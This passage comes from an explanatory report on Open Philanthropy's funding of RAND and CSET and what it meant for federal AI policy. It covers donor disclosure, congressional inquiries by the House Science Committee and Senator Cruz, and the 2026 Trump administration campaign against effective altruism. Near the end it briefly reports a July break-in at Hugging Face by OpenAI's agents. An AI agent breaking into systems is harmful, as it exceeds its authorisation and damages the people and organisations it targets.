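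Murdick's views were close to the funder's but not identical. He agreed that mishandling AI could create existential risks in the long term, and added that people also had a "great opportunity to screw it up right now". None of this suggests that CSET took instructions. But CSET never had a test as clear as RAND's, in which a finding went against the warnings of RAND's leaders.

### Can readers tell who paid?

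RAND only partly kept its promise to disclose the source of funding for published research in the biological weapons study. The study's funding note lists "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming any donors. Open Philanthropy's $14 million biosecurity gift is a likely source. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny had designated the gift for "policy and technical research", and payments probably began in 2023. Readers could not learn this from the study, and RAND's list of funders includes Open Philanthropy but does not connect its money with this report.

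CSET lists its donors by size of gift, and the list has become less informative. In 2023 the top band started at $100 million and contained only Open Philanthropy. On the current list, the top band starts at $10 million and still contains only Open Philanthropy, while the next runs from $1 million to just under $10 million. Open Philanthropy gave at least ten times as much as the second-largest donor, but a reader of the current list might think it gave only slightly more.

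The Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a less militarised foreign policy, grades other think tanks on donor transparency using a five-point scale. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* gives one point each for publishing a list of donors, having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and updating the list every year. It gives two more for listing exact donation amounts, or one for grouping them into at least four bands. CSET uses six bands but has an anonymous donor who gave between $15,000 and $199,999, so it could score at most three.

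That level of disclosure is respectable by American standards. Of the 50 prominent think tanks Quincy studied, 18 disclosed no donors. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?*, from September 2025, found that 35 per cent of the North American think tanks it surveyed disclose their sources of funding. RAND and CSET are more open than many of their peers, and so is Open Philanthropy, which published most of the grant amounts itself.

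But disclosure rules tend not to cover donors like Open Philanthropy. Quincy's database covers governments and defence contractors but leaves out private foundations, because tracking every donor would have taken too much work. The law Quincy proposes would make think tanks name corporate and government donors above $10,000, and would not apply to Good Ventures either. Senate witnesses, unlike House witnesses, don't have to disclose conflicts of interest, according to Quincy. So when Alstott recommended rules for AI developers to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, he had no duty to say who was funding RAND's work on AI.

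### Is advising the government ordinary work?

Hiday was right that think tanks exist to advise policymakers. The Quincy Institute describes think tank staff advising Congress and the executive branch on pending legislation, writing questions for hearings and helping to draft bills. Brookings helped design the Marshall Plan, and Robert McNamara relied heavily on RAND while running the Vietnam War. So it is normal for RAND to help write part of an executive order, and critics were wrong to treat the help itself as a scandal.

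However, the same history shows that ordinary work can have great influence, sometimes for the worse, and that work usually happens out of public view. Lobbyists have to register and list the bills they work on, while think tank researchers who give similar advice generally do not. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist whom Quincy cites, argues that funding think tanks "can be as valuable as spending on lobbyists" because governments regulate it less. Hiday's defence shows that RAND did nothing unusual, but it will not satisfy anyone who objects to the usual practice.

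Paid advice also differs from free advice. When an agency hires RAND, the agency pays for the advice. When an official consults a RAND researcher whose time is funded by a gift, the donor is in effect paying for the government's advice. The official may ask the same question in both cases, but the free advice is available only on subjects that a donor has chosen to support.

RAND's safeguards are also weakest for advice given outside its research publications. RAND describes its quality review as applying to those publications. Alstott's licensing plan was not a RAND report, as he stressed himself, and the drafts RAND staff sent to the White House were not publications. The bioweapons study went through several rounds of review and is public, but the advice that may have changed federal policy remains private, and RAND has not described any comparable review of it.

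### What research on think tanks has found

The closest study of how donors affect think tanks concerns nuclear weapons. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) surveyed the funding of 45 of the world's top think tanks and interviewed staff and grant managers. Effectively all the think tanks had accepted money from companies or governments with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons. The researchers concluded that this money has "real effects on intellectual freedom".

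Direct interference was rare, though one former employee said a think tank had cancelled a project at a major funder's request (Responsible Statecraft, 2023). Self-censorship was more common. Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, quotes the researchers as saying analysts often adjust their language or conclusions, or "more commonly, avoid certain topics altogether". A grant manager said recipients know they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal".

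That kind of pressure works without any instructions, so a firewall around editing does not remove it. It should be stronger at RAND's AI programmes than at CSET, because RAND's gifts came one at a time. But the study has an important weakness, because almost every think tank in its sample took the money, leaving no unfunded group for comparison, and its conclusion depends on interviews. Weapons makers also want something more specific from research than Open Philanthropy does.

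Donors can also have an effect by choosing whom to support. Egeland and Pelopidas argue that generous funders influence "which questions are asked and which expert milieus are enabled to thrive". Even if a researcher in a favoured group is sincere and never self-censors, the donor will still have changed what policymakers hear, because that researcher has a job and somebody with different views does not. The Quincy Institute cautions that donors may seek out people who already agree with them, and that its figures do not show that money causes anyone's opinions.

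Open Philanthropy had unusual power to choose which AI safety work to fund. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, calculate that it had put $330 million into the field by 2023, more than any other grantmaker. The money paid for training young researchers, supporting academics and starting new organisations. Campos and Schiff write that the importance of this funding is "difficult to overstate", and that it let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels.

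Campos and Schiff also help explain why those preferences matter so much. A donor trying to prevent an AI catastrophe that has never happened can't measure its progress directly, the way an environmental donor can check whether a river is getting cleaner. As Campos and Schiff note, it has to use indirect indicators that depend on its own theory of how AI will develop. It is likely to think better of people who share that theory, which can narrow a field even if the donor wants to hear disagreement. Other scholars they cite have called AI safety a "near-monoculture".

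Open Philanthropy can fairly answer that hardly anyone else would have paid for this work. That is a good defence of the spending, but by making it Open Philanthropy also admits that the spending affected which experts were available.

### Government, defence and technology money

The alternatives to Open Philanthropy's money have problems too. The federal government gave RAND over $1.4 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute, about 25 times everything Open Philanthropy is known to have given it for AI and biosecurity. The usual argument for government money is that agencies, unlike private donors, answer to elected politicians. But a researcher who depends on the Pentagon may find it hard to tell it that a programme should not exist.

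RAND has a stricter rule for defence companies. It refuses money from firms, or parts of firms, whose main business is supplying the Department of Defense. The rule protects RAND from a conflict of interest, since it advises the department on what to buy. It would not have stopped gifts from Good Ventures, even though Moskovitz and Tuna owned shares in Anthropic while RAND was advising on rules for AI companies.

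Other think tanks do accept defence money, but in smaller amounts than Open Philanthropy gave CSET. Quincy found that leading defence contractors gave the 50 think tanks a total of at least $34.7 million over five years. Foreign governments gave them at least $110 million. Open Philanthropy committed $102 million to CSET alone. The contractor and government totals are minimums because many think tanks keep their donors secret, but the comparison shows that CSET's founding support was exceptional. However, an arms manufacturer has a much more direct financial interest in defence policy than Moskovitz and Tuna had in CSET's reports.

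Technology companies are the most likely replacement for Open Philanthropy's money in AI research, and they have more to gain from the results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a well-known article that called for basing AI policy on scientific evidence. Five of that article's seventeen authors had ties, which it did not disclose, to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by the largest technology companies have more influence on other researchers but are more insular in what they cite. Both findings fit critics' worry about Open Philanthropy, that a rich funder can build a circle of experts who mostly listen to one another.

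Companies have a further advantage that foundations lack. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data scientists need to study their products. RAND ran into a mild form of this problem. Its bioweapons study depended on AI companies for secure access to their models, which it identifies only as "LLM A" and "LLM B". RAND's researchers said they wanted to keep readers from drawing mistaken conclusions about particular products. That may be a good reason, but the public cannot tell which company's chatbot answered questions about biological attacks more freely.

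CSET once avoided this problem. "We don't take money from corporations," Murdick told Schneider, and he said the same about governments. He thought that relying on philanthropy let CSET "speak truth to power". The current donor list includes Google.org, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, the data company Scale AI, the defence contractor Leidos and the National Science Foundation, a government agency. Most of these gave under $200,000, so they are unlikely to have much influence over CSET. But as CSET becomes less dependent on one foundation, it is taking money from companies that its research affects, including Nvidia, which fought the export limits that former CSET staff helped to write.

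### Where the safeguards stop

A discretionary gift leads to a series of decisions, and the later ones have much stronger safeguards. At RAND, the series is roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to trust with the money | Open Philanthropy | The published gift, usually with brief reasons |
| Which programmes receive it | Matheny | A list of programmes, usually without amounts |
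| Which projects to start and whom to hire | Heads of RAND's centres | The resulting reports and staff lists |
| What a study concludes | The researchers | The published report |
| What to tell officials in private | Individual staff | Very little |

Quality review covers the fourth decision, and the bioweapons study suggests that it works well. Critics who claimed that Open Philanthropy bought particular findings have no good example. Conflict-of-interest rules can also identify a researcher with a private interest in a project.

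Matheny's choices are harder to check. RAND's conflict rules may have required him to disclose his Anthropic trusteeship, but its public summary of those rules mentions no independent review of how the president allocates gifts. More importantly, Matheny already shared much of the donor's outlook, which a conflict rule would not address, so the donor's priorities could become RAND's without either of them doing anything improper.

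RAND could make this easier to judge with little effort by naming the donors behind each report and publishing how much of every gift went to each programme. It could also publish the written advice it gives officials, after a delay if necessary. Officials might then ask for less written advice, which is a real drawback, but outsiders currently have to rely on RAND's own account of what it contributed.

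## What did Congress and the Trump administration do with the charge?

Neither Congress nor the Trump administration is known to have produced new evidence that Open Philanthropy's money changed federal AI policy. In December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee asked NIST how its new AI Safety Institute would choose which outside researchers to fund. They did not name RAND as a candidate or mention Open Philanthropy. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz demanded that RAND explain its part in the AI executive order, but he could not compel an answer, and RAND does not appear to have published one. Trump's officials later attacked effective altruism in their campaign against AI regulation. RAND's federal work seems to have continued at least until September 2025, when its latest accounts end.

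### The House letter to NIST

Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter of 14 December 2023 to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Frank Lucas chaired the Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren was its senior Democrat. The other four signers, Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, led two of its subcommittees, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, 2023).

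The lawmakers praised NIST but criticised AI safety research, the field it was about to fund. They wrote that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts, and that researchers disagreed about what the field covered and how to define its terms. They also complained of organisations that kept their work secret, published results nobody could reproduce, or used tests that might not measure what they claimed to. They thought good tests for large language models could take years to develop, and they did not want NIST to rush.

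They asked NIST to hold anyone it funded to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money, and to brief the committee's staff on how it would make the awards. Such briefings are normally private, so outsiders cannot tell what NIST said.

The lawmakers mentioned RAND only in a footnote, citing its October 2023 paper on AI and biological attacks as an example of weakly reviewed research. The criticism had some merit at the time, because RAND had not yet published the results of its experiment. But it was aimed at one paper rather than RAND as a whole. The same committee had invited Matheny to testify six months earlier.

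Press accounts made RAND much more prominent. In February 2024, VentureBeat attributed to the lawmakers a concern about a partnership with RAND that does not appear in the letter. By March, VentureBeat was writing about a "potential grant" to RAND, which differs from a partnership because a partnership need not involve money. Both articles relied on Politico, whose reporter may have heard about the plan from someone in Congress or at NIST.

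DailyAI inferred from the footnote that RAND was the committee's real target, and predicted tighter regulation if RAND did research for the institute. It also read the letter as a rebuke to people who exaggerate AI's dangers, but the lawmakers had objected to speculation about "benefits or risks", so their complaint applied equally to companies that oversell their products. Nextgov's account, which didn't mention RAND, is closer to the text. Its readers would have concluded that the committee was worried about bad science rather than one donor.

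### What became of the planned awards

It is unclear whether NIST ever funded AI safety research at RAND or agreed to a partnership. At least two later awards for testing AI went to other organisations. In September 2024, NIST announced $6 million for Carnegie Mellon University to set up a joint centre on methods for testing AI. Under Trump, NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It then chose Signature Science to develop tests of what advanced models can do in chemistry and biology, under an agreement worth up to $3 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*. Neither award has a known connection to the 2023 plans.

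The institute had little money to give away in its first months. Rumman Chowdhury, the AI auditor who had testified beside Matheny in 2023, told VentureBeat that it was an "unfunded mandate" and that she knew of no plans for research grants. In March 2024 Senator Schumer announced that NIST would get up to $10 million to set up the institute. NIST (2024) told the House committee in written answers that it had asked Congress for $50 million for its AI work the following year, an increase of $41.7 million. That implies a starting budget of about $8.3 million, less than Open Philanthropy gave RAND in October 2023 alone.

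A NIST grant would therefore have added little to RAND's AI funding. But it could have greatly increased RAND's influence, because the institute was going to write guidelines for testing the most advanced models, and a research partner might have helped decide what to test for.

Lucas raised the institute again after a hearing in 2024, in written questions to Locascio. He asked why it needed so much money and why it had taken months to publish a statement of its aims. He did not ask about RAND, so either NIST had dropped the reported partnership by then or it was not one of his main worries.

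A planned appointment at NIST caused more trouble over effective altruism. In March 2024 two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that staff were threatening to resign because the institute was about to hire Paul Christiano. He had been Open Philanthropy's technical adviser and one of Anthropic's first trustees. The sources said the decision came from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and that managers had rushed it through. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order had assigned to NIST. Kaushik also understood why scientists used to careful measurement might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks.

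Christiano got the job, which linked Open Philanthropy's circle to the government's testing of AI more directly than a research grant to RAND would have. The lawmakers wrote the House letter three months earlier, so it could not have mentioned his appointment.

### Cruz's letters about borrowed staff

Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. On 1 July he began writing to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department to ask about staff on loan from outside organisations. He gave them until 15 July to answer.

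In the letter to Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz cited White House figures released that April. Agencies had finished all the tasks that the AI order set for its first 180 days, but had hired only 150 people for AI work. He suggested that borrowed experts might have done the rest of the work. A simpler explanation, which he also listed as a possibility, is that agencies gave the tasks to people they already employed. NIST alone had about 3,400 staff.

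His complaint about missing records was better supported. Agencies do not have to tell the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, when they borrow someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024), Congress's auditors praised the programme's flexibility in 2022 but found that the personnel office did not know how often agencies were using it. So nobody in Congress could look up how many AI specialists were on loan, or which organisations had lent them. A White House task force had recommended that agencies consider using such loans more.

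Cruz asked Raimondo for a list of everyone working for her department on these terms, with their titles, offices and duties, and for copies of the loan agreements. He also asked how many permanent employees the department had hired for AI work or moved to it. The department wanted Congress to fund 39 more full-time AI-related posts, 33 of them at NIST, and Cruz argued that the committee could not judge the funding request without knowing who was already there. His requests were reasonable, whatever his view of effective altruism. The agreements would have been especially useful. Ben Buchanan's, which the Washington Examiner obtained in 2026, showed that the government had reimbursed Georgetown for his pay.

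Cruz was less careful when he wrote about the donors. Citing a New York Post article, he told Raimondo that Moskovitz "is paying the salaries of his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. This was not true of Buchanan, but it may be partly true of fellows from the Horizon Institute, because Open Philanthropy funded Horizon and nonprofits like it can pay the people they lend to the government.

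The Senate Commerce Committee's press release announcing the inquiry, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, went further than Cruz's letter. It questioned whether the administration was using the Act to hire "Big Tech AI employees" temporarily, though the Act does not allow technology companies to lend employees to the government. Cruz's two examples of company influence were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, neither of whom was running one of the large AI companies.

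Horizon responds to such criticism by saying that its fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not screen applicants for ideology, the Washington Examiner reported. Even without screening, the programme could attract people who already worry about the same risks as its main funder.

Cruz also named two officials he considered too close to the AI industry. One was Christiano, whom he wrongly described as the head of the AI Safety Institute; Elizabeth Kelly was its director. He mentioned Christiano's former job at OpenAI but not his work for Open Philanthropy, which would have supported the accusation against Moskovitz much better. None of the four agencies appears to have published a reply.

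### Cruz's letter to Matheny

On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND and gave him until 27 September to respond. He alleged that the Biden administration had censored Americans on social media and was now using AI regulation to do it again, and he presented RAND's help with the AI order as part of that scheme. Some of his claims are much stronger than others.

| What Cruz wrote | How well it stands up |
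|---|---|
| RAND helped to draft the order, section 4 in particular | Well supported, though the extent is unknown |
| The order includes all six of Alstott's recommendations | Wrong on a strict reading |
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 | Right for its AI programme, though part of the money went to other work |
| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm" of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic | Wrong, though its main donors owned shares in Anthropic |
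| Matheny is a trustee at Anthropic | Nine months out of date |
| Matheny sits on the Horizon Institute's board | Supported by Horizon's website, which Cruz cites |
| RAND supported the administration's censorship | Cruz shows research contracts, but no act of censorship |

Matheny's seat on Horizon's board is the most valuable detail in the letter. He ran RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded to advise the government, and helped govern Horizon, which it funded to supply the government with staff. Horizon also places fellows at RAND. These ties gave critics good reason to treat RAND and Horizon as connected, but do not show that any fellow took instructions from Matheny.

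The censorship claim rests mainly on work that RAND did for the Department of Homeland Security. In September 2021 the department hired RAND to study which of its missions were vulnerable to false information, and in June 2022 it gave RAND a no-bid contract to plan further research. RAND runs a federally funded research centre for the department, so this was ordinary business. Nothing in Cruz's description suggests that RAND asked anyone to delete a post. He acknowledged in a footnote that the Biden administration froze millions of dollars for such research in the summer of 2022, after a public outcry.

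Cruz also cited two RAND publications. One, from May 2023, discussed virtual worlds and the difficulty of tracking false information in them. He described this as a call for the government to "spy". The other, an April 2024 paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, supports his case better. They suggested that the government could set basic requirements for how AI platforms moderate content, such as filters on what users type and what the system produces, or else make developers liable for content. Anyone who thinks the government should stay out of what chatbots may say has reason to object to that. But the paper appeared six months after Biden signed the order, so it is poor evidence of what RAND was trying to achieve when it advised the drafters.

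Section 4 of the order also had little to do with opinions. The provisions that came closest were those on detecting and labelling AI-generated content. The reporting requirements, where RAND's influence is most likely, were about security.

The federal government, not Open Philanthropy, paid for the two contracts Cruz complained about. Cruz quoted Kamala Harris telling reporters that disinformation was one of the greatest threats to democracy. But disinformation was hardly a priority for Open Philanthropy, whose critics on the left wanted officials to give the subject more attention, so the Biden administration's interest in it must have come mostly from elsewhere.

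Cruz made five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) summarises. He asked RAND to:

- explain in detail its role in drafting the AI order
- identify staff who had advised the government on the order, who had come to RAND from federal jobs since Biden signed it, or who had received pay from another organisation
- identify its federal grants and contracts on AI or false information since Biden took office
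- list its meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023
- hand over the documents and research it had given the federal government since Biden took office.

A list of meetings, with the names of the people who advised on the order, would have revealed much of what is still unknown about RAND's role, and RAND's drafts would have revealed nearly all of it. But the last request, at least as the Benton Institute summarised it, covered more than three and a half years of work by an organisation whose main client is the federal government. RAND could not have met it in two weeks, and some of the material was presumably classified.

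Cruz's question about money covered only federal grants and contracts. He did not ask about the terms of Open Philanthropy's gifts or how Matheny had spent them, so even a complete reply might have done little to prove or disprove the central accusation, that a private donor had bought influence.

### Why the inquiry went no further

As a member of the minority, Cruz could ask for documents but could not issue a subpoena alone. Axios had predicted in July that his letters could start a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025. No published finding about RAND has followed.

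In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department about another organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy has also funded. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reports that he asked about foreign organisations' political activity on American AI policy and complained that the Biden administration was coordinating with Britain and the European Union without direction from Congress.

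As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Sen. Ted Cruz demanded answers from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit he accused of using federal grants to promote state AI laws. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* links the group to a Texas bill whose first version, Cruz said, resembled strict European rules.

Cruz also kept complaining about censorship. In October 2025 he released a report on the federal cybersecurity agency's pressure on social media companies and announced plans for a bill to stop officials from applying such pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* (2025) records his warning that the same methods could distort what people learn from AI. He seems to have been interested in Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND mainly as one example of a wider push for regulation, and that example was probably less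 useful to him after Trump cancelled the AI order.

Stories about RAND's influence cited both the House and Senate letters, but their objections differed. In the House letter, Lucas and Lofgren wanted NIST to fund AI safety research but to make sure that it was good. NIST could have satisfied them with an open competition and proper review, and RAND could have done so by publishing better studies. In the Senate letter, Cruz objected to the regulation that such research might support, so better research would not have satisfied him. The House letter drew support from both parties because it left open which risks were real, so its signers could agree on how to judge evidence even if they disagreed about what it would show.

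### The Trump administration's attack on effective altruism

Trump's officials made a much broader version of the charge and hardly mentioned RAND or the details of the AI order. In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, citing catastrophic risks. Trump replied that such fears were a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department's technology office then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks repeated his phrase from the year before, "Doomer Industrial Complex", and argued that groups linked to the movement were seeking rules that could handicap the United States against other countries.

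The posts were part of an organised campaign of pro-AI memes. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the campaign as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also attacked the movement, accusing it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

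The movement was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, and their average age was 32. She reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and feared that slower AI development would bring down share prices. Attacking a small, unfamiliar group was a way to discredit a worry that many others shared. The attacks do not seem to have worked. A poll published around that time found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began.

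None of these officials names RAND or CSET in the remarks that Scribner and Forlini quote, possibly because attacking RAND would have been awkward for the Pentagon, which has relied on its research for decades. Scribner illustrates the movement's reach with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which was unrelated to Biden's order.

The administration's actions were also less hostile to AI safety than its posts. By the time of the campaign, it had accepted safety evaluations and issued its own order on advanced models. The renamed institute had an agreement with Signature Science to test for chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone make a weapon, one of the dangers that Open Philanthropy's grantees had urged officials to take seriously.

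By October 2026 the accusation had also shifted from the people who advised Biden to the groups campaigning for a slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to exploit the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face that July. A week after the companies disclosed the break-in, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow down the automation of AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the letter.

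Wang's evidence is mostly connections. He notes, for example, that one of Guidelight's leaders has had an account on an effective altruist forum since 2015, used to work for the philanthropic adviser Longview, and now advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These facts make it likely that the organisers shared an outlook, but they don't show that anyone planned the campaign before the break-in. People alarmed by an event often organise soon after it.

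Wang also points out that two members of Congress who introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure had accepted donations from Anthropic. One of them, Jay Obernolte, had signed the House letter in 2023. He was then asking NIST to be more sceptical of AI safety research, so he is an unlikely effective altruist. He may have changed his mind because of the donations, but the break-in gave him another reason, and it was the kind of concrete evidence that he and his colleagues had said was missing.

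### RAND's and CSET's standing since January 2025

RAND does not seem to have lost federal business in the first months of Trump's second term. Its income from contracts and grants was at least $419 million in the year to September 2025, compared with $396.3 million two years earlier. The federal share of the American part of that income rose from 88 to 92 per cent. Trump was president for more than eight months of the latest year, so a decision to cut RAND off would probably have shown up in the accounts.

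The figures show little more than that. Many federal contracts run for several years, so some of the income came from work that agencies had ordered under Biden. RAND also does far more research on defence and health than on AI, so the total could rise even if its AI work for the government fell sharply. The accounts closed a year before the Pentagon began posting about effective altruism, and it is not known whether RAND has lost any contracts since then.

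CSET had much less federal money to lose. Gifts have been its main funding, and the National Science Foundation is the only federal agency among the donors it is known to have listed. Its standing with the government depends more on whether officials want its briefings and hire its staff. In 2025 Trump closed one route into government when he shut the technology directorate at the National Security Council, where Tarun Chhabra, Buchanan and Saif Khan had worked. There is no evidence that he did so because of CSET.

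It is unclear whether officials still consult CSET as often as before. CSET counted more than 300 briefings in 2023, and a comparable count for 2026 would be a better guide to its standing than Trump officials' posts about effective altruism.
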